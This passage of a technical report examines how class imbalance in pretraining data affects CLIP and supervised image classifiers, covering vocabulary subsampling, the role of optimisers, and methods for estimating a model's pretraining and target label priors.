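ImageNet-Captions has about 449,000 ImageNet images with their original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. LAIONet has 3.26 million images from LAION-400M whose captions match an ImageNet class, and its class sizes are far more uneven. The comparison on YFCC-15M is less direct because a supervised classifier can learn only from the images with class labels.

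Class frequency correlates less with CLIP's predictions and accuracy than with an ordinary classifier's in every comparison, and the difference is larger for predictions than for accuracy. On ImageNet-Captions, CLIP chose frequent classes hardly more often than rare ones, yet it was somewhat more accurate on the frequent ones. Weak representation of the rare classes could explain this remaining accuracy gap, as could those classes being harder to classify.

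Wen and colleagues also examined 41 published CLIP models trained on 12 million to 2.5 billion pairs. The correlations were generally lower for models trained on more data.

### Captions, data and scale

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of captions by training CLIP on the ImageNet-Captions images with texts of increasing detail. The texts ranged from templates such as "a photo of a payphone", which contain no more information than a class label, to combinations of the title, description and tags. With more detailed text, overall accuracy rose and the correlation between class frequency and accuracy fell. But even the CLIP models trained on templates had much less prediction bias than supervised classifiers, so informative captions cannot be the whole explanation.

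Wen and colleagues also tested the effect of the training data by drawing several versions of LAIONet, each as large as ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy followed frequency less closely when they gave LAIONet the milder class imbalance of ImageNet-Captions. The skew of web data therefore makes CLIP more biased, although it affects CLIP less than it affects a supervised classifier.

Variety within each class seems to weaken the link between class frequency and accuracy. LAIONet keeps an image only if its caption is similar enough to the class definition, and a looser threshold lets in more varied images. Models trained on the more varied versions had lower correlations between frequency and accuracy. The threshold probably also changes how many images each class keeps, so variety may not be the only cause.

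Wen and colleagues trained models on random subsets of LAIONet, from 1/32 of the images up to all of them. As the data grew, accuracy rose and its correlation with class frequency fell. Random subsets keep the class proportions roughly the same, so the improvement must come from having more images. Using a text network from OpenAI's CLIP and keeping it fixed during training helped further. When they let that network change, it overfitted, and the results were similar to training a text network from scratch.

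CLIP can also learn from images of things outside the test classes, which a supervised classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes cannot use because it has no labels for them. On YFCC-15M, CLIP's correlations with class frequency were lower after training on the full dataset than after training on only the 2.9 million images that matched an ImageNet class. Wen and colleagues suggest that the additional concepts share useful information with the test classes.

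Several other changes had no noticeable effect, including different image and text networks, stronger image augmentation and larger batches. The batch size result is a little surprising, because the number of classes competing at each step mattered a great deal for supervised classifiers.

### Why a small set of competing classes protects a rare one

A supervised ImageNet classifier compares every training image with all 1,000 classes, while CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch. In ImageNet-Captions, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains only about 600 different classes, and these change from batch to batch. Web data cover far more concepts, so each batch contains a much smaller share of them.

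Wen and colleagues imitated this in supervised training with vocabulary subsampling. At each step, the classifier chooses among a limited set of classes, its vocabulary, which includes every class in the batch. If the set is still too small, the method adds other classes at random, favouring the frequent ones. They tried vocabularies of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 classes. Smaller vocabularies reduced prediction bias more, and intermediate ones also improved accuracy. About 100 classes worked best on ImageNet-Captions. Subsampling made the supervised classifier about as robust to imbalance as a CLIP model trained on templates.

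The difference comes from how training changes the logits. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to class k for a training image. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, raises the logit of class k in proportion to 1 − p_k if k is the correct class and lowers it in proportion to p_k otherwise.

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 images of dogs and 10 of otters. If all classes compete on every image, each dog image pushes the otter logit down a little, and only the 10 otter images push it up. The classifier therefore learns not to predict "otter" when an image is unclear, which is how the label prior enters the model.

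If "otter" is missing from the vocabulary, a dog image no longer pushes the otter logit down. But the vocabulary for an otter image always includes "otter", because it is the correct answer. Subsampling therefore removes many of the downward pushes on the otter logit and none of the upward ones. The table shows how this changes the competition between the two classes.

| Vocabulary | Dog images that compete with "otter" | Otter images that compete with "dog" | Ratio |
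|---|---|---|---|
| All classes every time | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 to 1 |
| "Dog" always present, "otter" present for 1 in 100 dog images | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| "Dog" present for half of the otter images, "otter" for 1 in 2,000 dog images | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 |

More generally, let r_k be the probability that class k is in the vocabulary when the image shows something else. If the classes enter independently of one another, the classifier learns a prior proportional to

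P(k) / r_k

instead of P(k). When r_k is proportional to P(k), as in the last row, the skew cancels completely. This is the same cancellation that makes an ideal CLIP model indifferent to how common a caption is. In practice, the most frequent classes are in almost every batch. Their r_k cannot rise above 1, so some of the skew remains.

This calculation is idealised, and Wen and colleagues offer their explanation as an intuition rather than a proof. They add that a small vocabulary may also help because training keeps widening the margins around frequent classes even after the classifier labels every training image correctly. With fewer competing classes per step, this widening should distort the other classes' vectors less.

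Adding the extra classes with equal probability gave slightly weaker results than adding them by frequency. Based on the formula, one reason may be that an equal r_k for all classes would leave the skew in place. Wen and colleagues instead suspect that drawing classes by frequency leads to better features.

### Using the method in other models

As an extreme test, Wen and colleagues cut some ImageNet-Captions classes to one image or removed their images altogether. CLIP trained from scratch failed on these classes too. It did much better with a fixed text network from OpenAI's CLIP, because that network had already learned the class names in its own pretraining.

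Using the same text vectors to represent classes helped a supervised classifier very little. When 50 classes had no training images, accuracy improved slightly on only a few of them. Once Wen and colleagues added vocabulary subsampling, the classifier generalised to the missing classes about as well as CLIP. The text vectors gave each missing class a suitable position, but ordinary training still trained the image network not to place images there.

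The method also improved DINO, which learns from images without labels or captions. DINO trains one network to match another network's output on a different crop of the same image. The output measures the image's similarity to 65,536 learned vectors, called prototypes, which act somewhat like classes. On uneven data, many prototypes can become nearly identical, so Wen and colleagues used only a random selection of them at each training step. They tested the resulting features by training a linear classifier on them for each of 12 image datasets.

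| Pretraining data | Prototypes used at each step | Mean score on 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All 65,536 | 60.8 |
| LAIONet | All 65,536 | 56.7 |
| LAIONet | 1,024 of 65,536 | 58.0 |
| LAIONet | 4,096 of 65,536 | 59.1 |
| LAIONet | 16,384 of 65,536 | 60.0 |
| LAIONet | All of a smaller set of 16,384 | 57.1 |

Random selection recovered 3.3 of the 4.1 points that DINO lost when it trained on LAIONet instead of ImageNet. A permanently smaller set recovered only 0.4 points, so most of the gain came from changing the selection. Since this test trains a new classifier for each dataset, the gain must come from better features. The scores are averages over datasets, so they do not show whether the rare classes gained most.

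### How a clean trend can hide a weak correlation

Udandarao and colleagues found a log-linear rise in averages over many concepts, while Wen and colleagues found a weak correlation across individual classes. The invented example below, with four classes at each of three frequencies, shows how both results can be true.

| Samples per class | Accuracy of the four classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 50% |
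| 1,000 | 26%, 46%, 66%, 86% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 32%, 52%, 72%, 92% | 62% |

Mean accuracy at each frequency rises by exactly 6 points per tenfold increase in frequency, so its correlation with log frequency is 1. Across the 12 individual classes, the rank correlation is only 0.24. Frequency has the same effect in both calculations, but classes of equal frequency differ by up to 60 points, and averaging removes those differences.

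Accuracy varies more among real classes, but averages over large bins still form a smooth line. Accuracies within a bin here have a standard deviation of 22 points, so the mean of 100 classes has a standard error of only about 22 / √100 = 2.2 points. A 6-point rise between bins is then easy to see, even though frequency is a poor predictor of accuracy for any one class.

Wen and colleagues grouped the ImageNet classes by frequency and found that CLIP's average accuracy was lower for the rare groups, but that accuracy varied widely within each group. In YFCC-15M, they counted fewer than ten samples for 29 of the 1,000 classes. A CLIP model trained on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of those 29 classes. Its accuracy was 88%, 94% and 100% on the three classes with three samples each, and 0% on one of the classes with a single sample. The counts come from searching captions,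 so some may be too low.

Similarity between classes accounts for part of the spread in per-class accuracy. CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million pairs tended to fail on classes that they could hardly separate from most others, while those trained on at least 400 million pairs failed mainly on classes with a few very close neighbours. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, which models may never learn to tell apart, even with more data.

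How closely models appear to follow frequency also depends on the test classes. Udandarao and colleagues pooled 17 classification datasets, while Wen and colleagues' main results cover only ImageNet. When Wen and colleagues tested seven other datasets, correlations mostly stayed weak for models trained on at least 400 million pairs, except on birds, flowers and satellite images. Parashar and colleagues found the widest gaps between head and tail classes by counted frequency on the same three datasets. ImageNet therefore seems to understate how much frequency matters for specialised subjects.

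Differences in counting probably explain less. Wen and colleagues searched captions for class names and synonyms, ignored word order, and excluded some misleading words by hand. Unlike Udandarao and colleagues, they did not check the images. Errors in the counts weaken any correlation with accuracy, but for ImageNet classes in LAION-400M, Wen and colleagues' counts had a correlation of 0.83 with those of Parashar and colleagues. If the two sets of counts had independent errors of similar size, the errors would lower a correlation with accuracy by only about 9%, since √0.83 is about 0.91. The reduction could be larger because both methods rely on captions and may miss the same images. For textures, the correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.48.

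### How the optimiser affects rare classes

Wen and colleagues trained CLIP with AdamW but the supervised classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which complicates the comparison. AdamW and SGD are optimisers, the rules that turn the gradient of the loss into changes to the model's parameters, and the choice of optimiser can affect how quickly a model learns rare classes.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain the difference with a simplified problem. Each class k has a share π_k of the data and one parameter w_k, whose best value is zero. Gradient descent with step size α multiplies the parameter by the same factor at every step, so after t steps

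w_k(t) = (1 − απ_k)^t · w_k(0).

Suppose the most frequent class has a share of 0.1 and a rare one has a share of 0.0001. With a step size of α = 10, the frequent class reaches its best value in one step. The rare class loses 0.1% of its remaining error per step, so it still has about 37% of its initial error after 1,000 steps. A much larger step size would speed up the rare class but make the frequent one overshoot and become unstable.

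Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. In the simplified problem, the class frequency π_k multiplies both the gradient and its size, so it cancels. Sign descent, a simpler method that researchers often study in place of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. For a simple classifier with one distinct input per class, Kunstner and colleagues proved that under gradient descent the loss on class k at time t falls in proportion to 1 / (π_k t). A class 1,000 times rarer therefore takes about 1,000 times as long to reach the same low loss. Under sign descent, the rate does not depend on the class's frequency.

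The same difference appeared in neural networks. One experiment combined the ten classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with about 10,000 artificial classes of five images each, so that rare classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both. Gradient descent used all the images at every step, so small random batches that left out rare classes cannot be the cause. With a ResNet on ImageNet, SGD and Adam performed similarly when classes were equally common, but SGD fell behind when the kth most common class had a share of the data proportional to 1/k.

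Word frequencies in text roughly follow this 1/k pattern, known as Zipf's law. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. The number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to the number of different words, while the number sign descent needs grows with the square root of that number. However, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent when word frequencies fall off much faster than Zipf's law.

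Muon, a newer optimiser, appears to help with rare classes more than Adam does. It treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and rescales it so that all its main directions have equal strength, which keeps frequent classes from dominating the update. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a small language model to answer questions about invented people. The most frequent person had 196,608 training samples, and the rarest people had six each. All the optimisers did well on the frequent people, but on the rare ones Muon did better than Adam, and Adam did better than SGD.

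Many of these results concern how well a model fits its training data, and Kunstner and colleagues warn that theirs may not carry over to new examples. An optimiser can speed up learning from five images of a class, but those images still lack the variety of 5,000. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on test images in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, using versions of the CIFAR image datasets in which frequent classes had 20 times as many training images as rare ones. Muon was more accurate than a sign-based optimiser on the rare classes and about equally accurate on the frequent ones. Its advantage was largest early in training. In the linear model they analysed, gradient descent and a simplified Muon eventually reach the same solution, so the benefit in that model depends on stopping training early.

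Adam does not remove the effect of frequency. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports that a small network trained with Adam on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each, still learned the frequent digits first. When the rare digits were given more weight in the loss, the network no longer learned the frequent ones first.

Studies disagree about how much the optimiser affects image classifiers. Kunstner and colleagues also found that SGD fell behind Adam when training a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, on ImageNet with a 1/k skew. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) ran a similar test and found SGD only about 3% slower. It also found a gap between the two optimisers on data without a heavy tail, so class imbalance cannot be the gap's only cause. However, *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*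 (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) reports advantages for AdamW and Muon over SGD on imbalanced language, tabular and image tasks.

CLIP's use of AdamW rather than SGD may explain some of its lower dependence on class frequency, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The optimiser is unlikely to explain all of it, because vocabulary subsampling greatly reduced prediction bias in supervised classifiers that still used SGD. Training the same classifiers with AdamW would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the optimiser.

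## Estimating the pretraining prior when the data are closed

When the pretraining data are closed, as with OpenAI's CLIP, counts from LAION can serve as a rough substitute. The other option is to infer the pretraining prior, q, from the model's outputs. A model that tends to predict "beaver" for unclear pictures may have been trained on more beavers than otters. Such an estimate gives only the relative shares of the K classes in one task. It might indicate four beavers for every otter, but not the number of images of either.

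### Averaging the model's predictions

The simplest way to estimate the pretraining prior q is to average the model's posteriors over all the pretraining images. This average is exactly q if the model outputs the correct posterior for every image.

Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, used a similar average to choose prompts, the short texts into which a user inserts the class names. They first scored each prompt by the size of its logits. Several of the highest-scoring prompts for ImageNet contained the word "person", although ImageNet's classes are mostly objects and animals. The researchers suspected that common words produce high logits whatever the image shows, since "man", "woman" and "baby" are among the 100 most frequent words in LAION-400M. To correct for this, they subtracted each text's average logit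 over pretraining images, using the first 20,000 images of LAION-400M as a stand-in for CLIP's closed data.

As a check, Allingham and colleagues compared how often words appear in LAION-400M with the words' average logits on ImageNet images. The correlation was 0.09 before the subtraction and −0.03 after it. The subtraction removed the link with frequency, but the link was already weak, since a correlation of 0.09 means that word frequency accounts for less than 1% of the variation in average logits. An average logit also differs from the logarithm of an average probability, so it need not equal log q even on the true pretraining images.

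Someone without any pretraining images cannot, in general, estimate the pretraining prior by averaging the predicted probabilities over the images of their own task. Zhu and colleagues show this and call the average the naive estimate. Suppose again that beavers make up 80% of the relevant pretraining images and otters 20%. The beaver's flat tail is visible in five out of six beaver photographs, and the model is certain of its answer on those. The remaining beaver photographs look just like otter photographs. Of the pretraining images without a visible tail, 40% show beavers, so a calibrated model gives "beaver" a probability of 0.4 on each of them. The mean probabilities are then as follows.

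| | On beaver photographs | On otter photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of "beaver" | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Mean probability of "otter" | 0.1 | 0.6 |

On a test set with equally many beavers and otters, the average probability of "beaver" is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. Averaging over the pretraining images instead would give the true prior, 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.8. The naive estimate differs from the prior because it depends on the class shares of the images used for the average as well as on the model's bias.

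For two classes and a balanced dataset, Zhu and colleagues derive the size of the error. If q is the true share of beavers, the naive estimate is too low by

(q − 1/2) · (0.9 − 0.4),

which is 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15 in the example. The second factor measures how well the model tells the animals apart, so the naive estimate gets worse as the model gets better. A model that recognised every animal with certainty would average 0.5 on balanced data, whatever its pretraining data looked like.

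### Solving for the prior

Zhu and colleagues propose two better estimators, Method 1 and Method 2. Method 2, which this report calls the fixed-point method, is easier to explain after the naive estimate because both use the same table of mean probabilities.

The derivation starts from the fact that the average posterior over the pretraining images equals the prior:

q(y) = Σₓ P_q(x) · P_q(y | x).

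The pretraining images are a mixture of the K classes, so the law of total probability gives

P_q(x) = Σ_y′ P(x | y′) · q(y′).

Inserting the second equation into the first and changing the order of the sums leads to

q(y) = Σ_y′ q(y′) · [Σₓ P(x | y′) · P_q(y | x)].

The expression in square brackets is the mean probability that the model gives to class y on images of class y′. Under label shift, images of a class look the same in the pretraining data and in the later task, so this mean can come from labelled images of the task. Let P be the matrix with these means as its entries, where column j holds the mean prediction on images of class j. The equation then becomes

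q = Pq.

For the beavers, the first row gives q = 0.9 · q + 0.4 · (1 − q), so q = 0.8. Equivalently, the probability assigned to "otter" on beaver photographs, weighted by their share of the pretraining data (0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08), must equal the probability assigned to "beaver" on otter photographs, weighted by theirs (0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08).

With many classes, Zhu and colleagues solve the equation by iteration. They start with equal shares, multiply by P, rescale the result to sum to one, and repeat. In the example, the estimated share of beavers goes from 0.5 to 0.65 (the naive estimate), then to 0.725, 0.7625 and 0.781, and the remaining error halves at each step. The solution q is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1, also known as the stationary distribution of a Markov chain.

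The table shows both estimates for models that differ in how well they separate the two animals. The true prior is 0.8 for every model.

| Mean probability of "beaver" on beaver photographs | On otter photographs | Naive estimate | Fixed-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.515 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Any value |

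The model in the top row cannot distinguish the animals and always outputs the prior, so even the naive estimate is correct. The model in the bottom row always assigns probability 1 to a single animal, and its P is the identity matrix. Every q then satisfies q = Pq, so the equation does not determine q.

### Searching for the best offset

Method 1, the offset search, infers q from logit adjustment. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under label shift, subtracting the true log q from the logits gives the lowest possible error on balanced data among all classifiers that use only the zero-shot model's outputs. They therefore search for the q that gives the lowest error on labelled, balanced images when its log is subtracted, requiring the class shares to be non-negative and sum to one. They start with equal shares and take 2,000 steps of gradient descent.

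The proof shows that the true prior minimises the error, but other values may do equally well. In the beaver example, subtracting any prior with more than 40% beavers gives "beaver" if the tail is visible and "otter" if it is not. The error is the same for all of these priors, so minimising it cannot single out 0.8. In practice, as Chen and colleagues write, the search minimises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probabilities as well as the answers. In this example, its minimum is exactly at 0.8.

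Using cross-entropy has a curious consequence. Write b_k for the offset added to the logit z_k. The part of the loss that depends on the offsets is

mean over images of log Σ_k exp(z_k + b_k) − Σ_k b_k · (share of class k in the data).

This expression depends on the labels only through the class shares. At the minimum, the mean adjusted probability of each class equals its share. For balanced data that share is 1/K, so the offset search shifts the logits until the model gives every class the same average probability. In principle, someone could do the same with unlabelled images if they knew the set was balanced.

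The fixed-point method needs labels because it averages the predictions separately for each class, but the labelled set doesn't have to be balanced. It also seems to work better with small samples. Zhu and colleagues found that, with 16 labelled images per class, its estimates improved zero-shot accuracy more than those from the offset search.

### How wrong assumptions and small samples affect the estimates

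Both methods assume label shift and that the model's probabilities are correct. If a river camera films otters mostly at night while web photographs show them in daylight, the mean predictions on the camera's images no longer describe what the model would predict on the pretraining images. The equation q = Pq still has a solution, but it may not be the pretraining prior.

Overconfidence also changes the estimated prior. Suppose the model's logits in the beaver example were twice as large as they should be. Photographs without a visible tail would then get a "beaver" probability of about 0.31 instead of 0.4, and both methods would estimate a prior of 0.73 instead of 0.8, even though the model would have seen the same data and would give the same answer for every photograph.

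CLIP's training raises a more basic problem. Uchiyama and colleagues showed that an ideal CLIP model learns P(text | image) / P(text), a ratio that does not depend on how common the text is. Normalized over K classes, these ratios equal the posterior for equally common classes. Both methods would then estimate equal shares, however skewed the pretraining data were. An uneven estimate for a real CLIP model therefore reflects how the model departs from this ideal, and skewed data are one possible reason.

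A model that rarely confuses the classes causes difficulties long before P becomes the identity matrix. In the third row of the table above, the estimate depends on mean probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 for the wrong animal. With 16 otter photographs, a mean of 0.04 could come from one photograph with a "beaver" probability of 0.64 and 15 with a probability near zero. Leaving out that one photograph would move the estimated share of beavers from 0.8 to almost zero. The iteration can also stop too early, because Zhu and colleagues end it once the shares change by less than 0.0001 in total. If the model made only a tiny fraction of the mistakes in the example, the first step would meet this condition, and the method would return nearly equal shares.

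Zhu and colleagues give a bound on the sampling error of the fixed-point method. With N labelled images for each of K classes, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖q̂ − q‖₁ ≤ c · √( (K² / 2N) · ln(2K² / δ) ).

The left side is the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated shares. It can never exceed 2, because the true and estimated shares each add up to one. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 16 images per class and 95% confidence, the right side is about 740 · c. If c were 1, reducing the right side to 2 would take more than two million labelled images per class, so the bound guarantees nothing at the sample sizes people use. The true error may still be small, since the proof allows every probability to vary between 0 and 1, while most probabilities in a 1,000-class task are close to zero.

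The constant c depends on P and grows as the classes become easier to separate. It is 3.2 for the beaver example and 32 for the model in the third row of the table, which makes a tenth as many mistakes. The prior is therefore hard to estimate from an accurate model. The only information about it comes from the model's few mistakes, and the estimate is very sensitive to them.

### A check with a known prior

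To test the estimators, Zhu and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with a prior they had chosen. They picked two classes at random from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and removed images until one class made up between 0.1 and 0.9 of the data. They trained a ResNet-18 network on the result and estimated its training prior from test images alone. Averaged over five repetitions, the fixed-point method and the offset search both came close to the true prior at every setting. The naive estimate was far off, as the theory predicts.

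This check confirms the mathematics under favourable conditions. The training and test images came from the same source, so the label shift assumption held, and with two classes the sampling error was small. Most importantly, the network was an ordinary classifier, which learns the label prior as part of its task. The result may not carry over to CLIP, because CLIP learns from captions and compares each image with a changing set of alternatives.

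Even an ordinary classifier can end up with a prior that differs from the class frequencies in its training data. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, trained a network on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest, then averaged its predicted probabilities over the training images. This avoids the flaw in the naive estimate, because the average covers the same data whose prior is in question. The classes with the most training images had a larger share of the predicted probability than of the images, and the other classes had a smaller share. Bhat and colleagues suggest overfitting as a cause.

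The prior a model has learned is more useful for correcting the model than the class frequencies are, and Bhat and colleagues got slightly better accuracy by subtracting the learned prior. But because the two differ, an estimate of q from a model's outputs can exaggerate the skew of the pretraining data even if the estimator works perfectly.

### Photographs and sketches

A pretraining dataset can have different label priors for photographs and sketches. To test whether this matters, Zhu and colleagues used an open CLIP model and eight animal classes from DomainNet, which contains the same classes in several visual styles. They sampled 50 photographs and 50 sketches of each animal, then estimated the model's bias separately from the photographs, from the sketches, and from the first 20,000 images of LAION-400M, using Allingham and colleagues' method for the last estimate.

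The estimate from photographs was close to the one from LAION, probably because LAION consists largely of photographs. The estimate from sketches was quite different. For instance, the model favoured horses over elephants on photographs but did the reverse on sketches. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after subtracting an estimate.

| Correction | Sketches | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
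| None | 92.25% | 97.00% |
| Estimate from LAION-400M images | 89.50% | 97.50% |
| Estimate from images of the same style (offset search) | 93.00% | 97.75% |

The general estimate helped slightly on photographs and reduced accuracy on sketches. If the test used the 400 images drawn for each style, the matched estimate's gain on sketches, from 92.25% to 93.00%, is only three images, and the general estimate's loss, from 92.25% to 89.50%, is only eleven. The offset search may also have used the test images. The harm from a mismatched estimate is therefore better supported than the benefit of a matched one.

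The result complicates the idea of a single pretraining prior. The offset search estimates the model's bias on images like those of the task, so a new style of image needs a new estimate. A few hundred labelled images from the right domain can therefore give a more useful answer than averaging over real pretraining data, even though averaging seems like the most direct approach.

### Comparing estimates between models

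If the estimate describes the pretraining data, it should be the same for all models trained on those data. Zhu and colleagues estimated q for ImageNet with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model and subtracted it from the logits of two other CLIP models, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. This raised the accuracy of both models by roughly one percentage point, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that the estimate transfers between models with the same pretraining data.

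The models share more than their pretraining data, though. All three received the same class names, and a badly chosen name may mislead large and small networks in much the same way. They also had the same test images, with the same ambiguous classes. A bias from either source would transfer between the models as well as one from the pretraining data.

Comparing models trained on differently skewed data would be more informative. Chen and colleagues applied the offset search to three models on a task with 365 kinds of scenes. The largest estimated share was 57.5 times the smallest for OpenAI's CLIP, 63.3 times for OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION, and 60.2 times for MetaCLIP. MetaCLIP's developers capped the number of pairs per search phrase to reduce the skew, while LAION has no such cap. The similar ratios could mean that the cap had little effect on the skew among scenes, or that the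 estimates partly reflect something other than frequency, such as the names of the scenes.

These factors compare only the two most extreme classes, so similar values don't imply that the three models favour the same scenes. For any two of the models, zero-shot accuracy on a given scene differed by 10 to 12 percentage points on average. Models trained on original and resampled versions of one dataset, such as those of Liang and colleagues, would allow a cleaner test. If the estimate reflects the pretraining data, it should be more even for the model trained on the resampled version.

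### Why sorting classes by the estimated prior is circular

When Zhu and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes into thirds by estimated prior, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 78.0% in the top third, 69.8% in the middle and 57.2% in the bottom. Some of this gap may come from the sorting itself, because the estimates depend on the model's predictions.

Suppose instead that beavers and otters were equally common in the pretraining data, but "otter" was a poor name for the animal, so the text network placed the word too far from the otter images. The model might again give "beaver" a mean probability of 0.9 on beaver photographs and 0.4 on otter photographs. The matrix P would be the same as before, so the fixed-point method would again return 80% beavers and 20% otters. Otters would count as the tail class and have the lower accuracy, both because of their name and not their frequency.

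A class gets a low estimate when its images lose more probability to other classes than it gains from theirs. Such a class usually also has low accuracy, because an image that loses enough probability is misclassified. A hard class doesn't necessarily get a low estimate. If a model mistakes one warbler species for another as often as the reverse, both species have low accuracy but equal estimated shares. The circularity applies to classes that the model predicts too rarely, for whatever reason.

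Estimating the prior on half of the images and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove the effect of chance in the sample, but not the circularity, because the model makes the same kind of mistake on both halves. Sorting the classes by counted frequency avoids the circularity because the counts don't depend on the model. Using LAION counts, Parashar and colleagues found a gap of 9.6 points between head and tail classes on ImageNet for a model trained on LAION-400M. For a model trained on LAION-2B, the gap was 7 points, with 68.0% accuracy on head classes and 61.0% on tail classes.

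Their tail is only the rarest fifth of the classes. For a fairer comparison, the upper two thirds in Zhu and colleagues' results can be combined, which gives an average of 73.9%, or 16.7 points more than the lowest third. The gap is considerably wider with estimated priors than with counts. This comparison is rough because the models differ and because errors in the counts narrow the gap by putting some classes in the wrong group. It still suggests that a good part of the original 20.8-point gap comes from sorting the classes by the model's own preferences.

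A gap remained even after Chen and colleagues subtracted the estimated prior from zero-shot CLIP's logits. Accuracy was 83.6% for the ImageNet classes with the highest estimates and 53.8% for those with the lowest. If the estimate captured only a simple preference for some classes, subtracting it should have removed most of the gap. The classes with low estimates therefore probably have other problems, such as weak representation or misleading names, that no offset can fix.

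### Estimated priors and counted frequencies

To find out what the estimates measure, researchers could compare them with counts for the same classes, using a model with open pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues do not report such a comparison for CLIP. The closest substitute comes from Wen and colleagues, who compared the number of test images a model assigns to each ImageNet class with the class's counted frequency. The number of assigned images is a cruder form of the naive estimate because it uses the model's top answer instead of its probabilities.

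The naive estimate followed class frequency much less closely for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers. This fits the CIFAR-10 check, in which the estimators recovered the prior of an ordinary classifier, and the theory that CLIP's training largely cancels the frequency of the text. The fixed-point method could in principle follow class frequency more closely, but it starts from the same predictions, and if these hardly depend on frequency, it can recover little.

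Together with the low correlation that Allingham and colleagues found for single words, this suggests that an estimated q for CLIP reflects the model's prediction bias much more than the class frequencies in its pretraining data. A low estimate means that the model predicts the class too rarely. Rarity on the web is one possible cause, but apparently not the main one for ImageNet classes. The link between the estimate and web frequency may be stronger for birds or flowers, where CLIP's accuracy follows counted frequency more closely.

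### Estimating the target prior

Older methods for label shift solve a related but different problem. They assume the training prior is known and estimate the target prior, t, from unlabelled images of the new setting.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's 2002 method starts with the training prior as its estimate of the target prior. It multiplies each predicted class probability by the ratio of the estimated target prior to the training prior, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and averages them over the new images. This average becomes the next estimate, and the procedure repeats until the values settle. The method cannot be applied directly to a zero-shot CLIP model because it requires the training prior q, which is unknown.

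Lipton, Wang and Smola's method from 2018 uses a confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. The matrix comes from labelled data, and the method solves for the class shares that would produce the answers the model gives on the new images. The same idea works with mean probabilities. Suppose the model in the beaver example gives "beaver" a mean probability of 0.55 on the photographs from a new river. Then

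0.9 · t + 0.4 · (1 − t) = 0.55,

so t = 0.3, and three in ten animals there are beavers. The calculation doesn't use q at all.

A full correction needs both the pretraining prior and the target prior, but the conditions that make one easy to estimate make the other hard. If the model recognises every animal with certainty, its average prediction on the new photographs equals the target prior, but its outputs contain no information about the pretraining prior. If it cannot tell the animals apart, its average prediction equals the pretraining prior, and the target prior cannot be estimated from its outputs.

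### Poor class names and real imbalance

A user who has only class names and unlabelled images knows neither prior. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation in a system that learns new classes in stages. A wildlife survey, for example, might add several species at once, each with a name but no labelled photographs. Zero-shot CLIP produces the first labels, and it usually predicts some of the new classes far more often than others.

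Tang and colleagues distinguish two causes. Name bias means that CLIP scores a class too low because of how its name is worded, for example when an aircraft variant is listed without its manufacturer. True imbalance means that some classes are more common than others in the new images, regardless of the pretraining data. The user should remove the first and keep the second, but both look like a constant added to a class's logit, so the user cannot tell them apart from the predictions alone.

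Their solution uses the similarity between images as a second source of information:

1. They shift the logits until every class has the same total probability over the new images. This is the same condition that the offset search meets on balanced data, but here nobody knows whether the data are balanced.
2. Starting from these evened-out predictions, they group the images with a clustering method that compares the images' feature vectors. The method revises the probabilities of each image but never uses an uneven prior, so any imbalance that appears must come from the images.
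3. They compare the class shares after clustering with CLIP's original shares and with equal shares. If the result is closer to the original shares, they keep CLIP's predictions as they were. Otherwise they use the evened-out ones.

In formulas, let u be the equal shares, p̄ CLIP's original shares and r̄ the shares after clustering. The test computes

ρ = ⟨r̄ − u, p̄ − u⟩ / ‖p̄ − u‖²,

which measures how much of the original imbalance the clustering reproduces, and keeps the original predictions if ρ is above 1/2. Suppose CLIP assigns 70% of the probability to beavers and 30% to otters. If clustering gives 66% and 34%, then ρ = 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8, and the imbalance is probably real. If it gives 53% and 47%, then ρ = 0.15, and the names are probably to blame.

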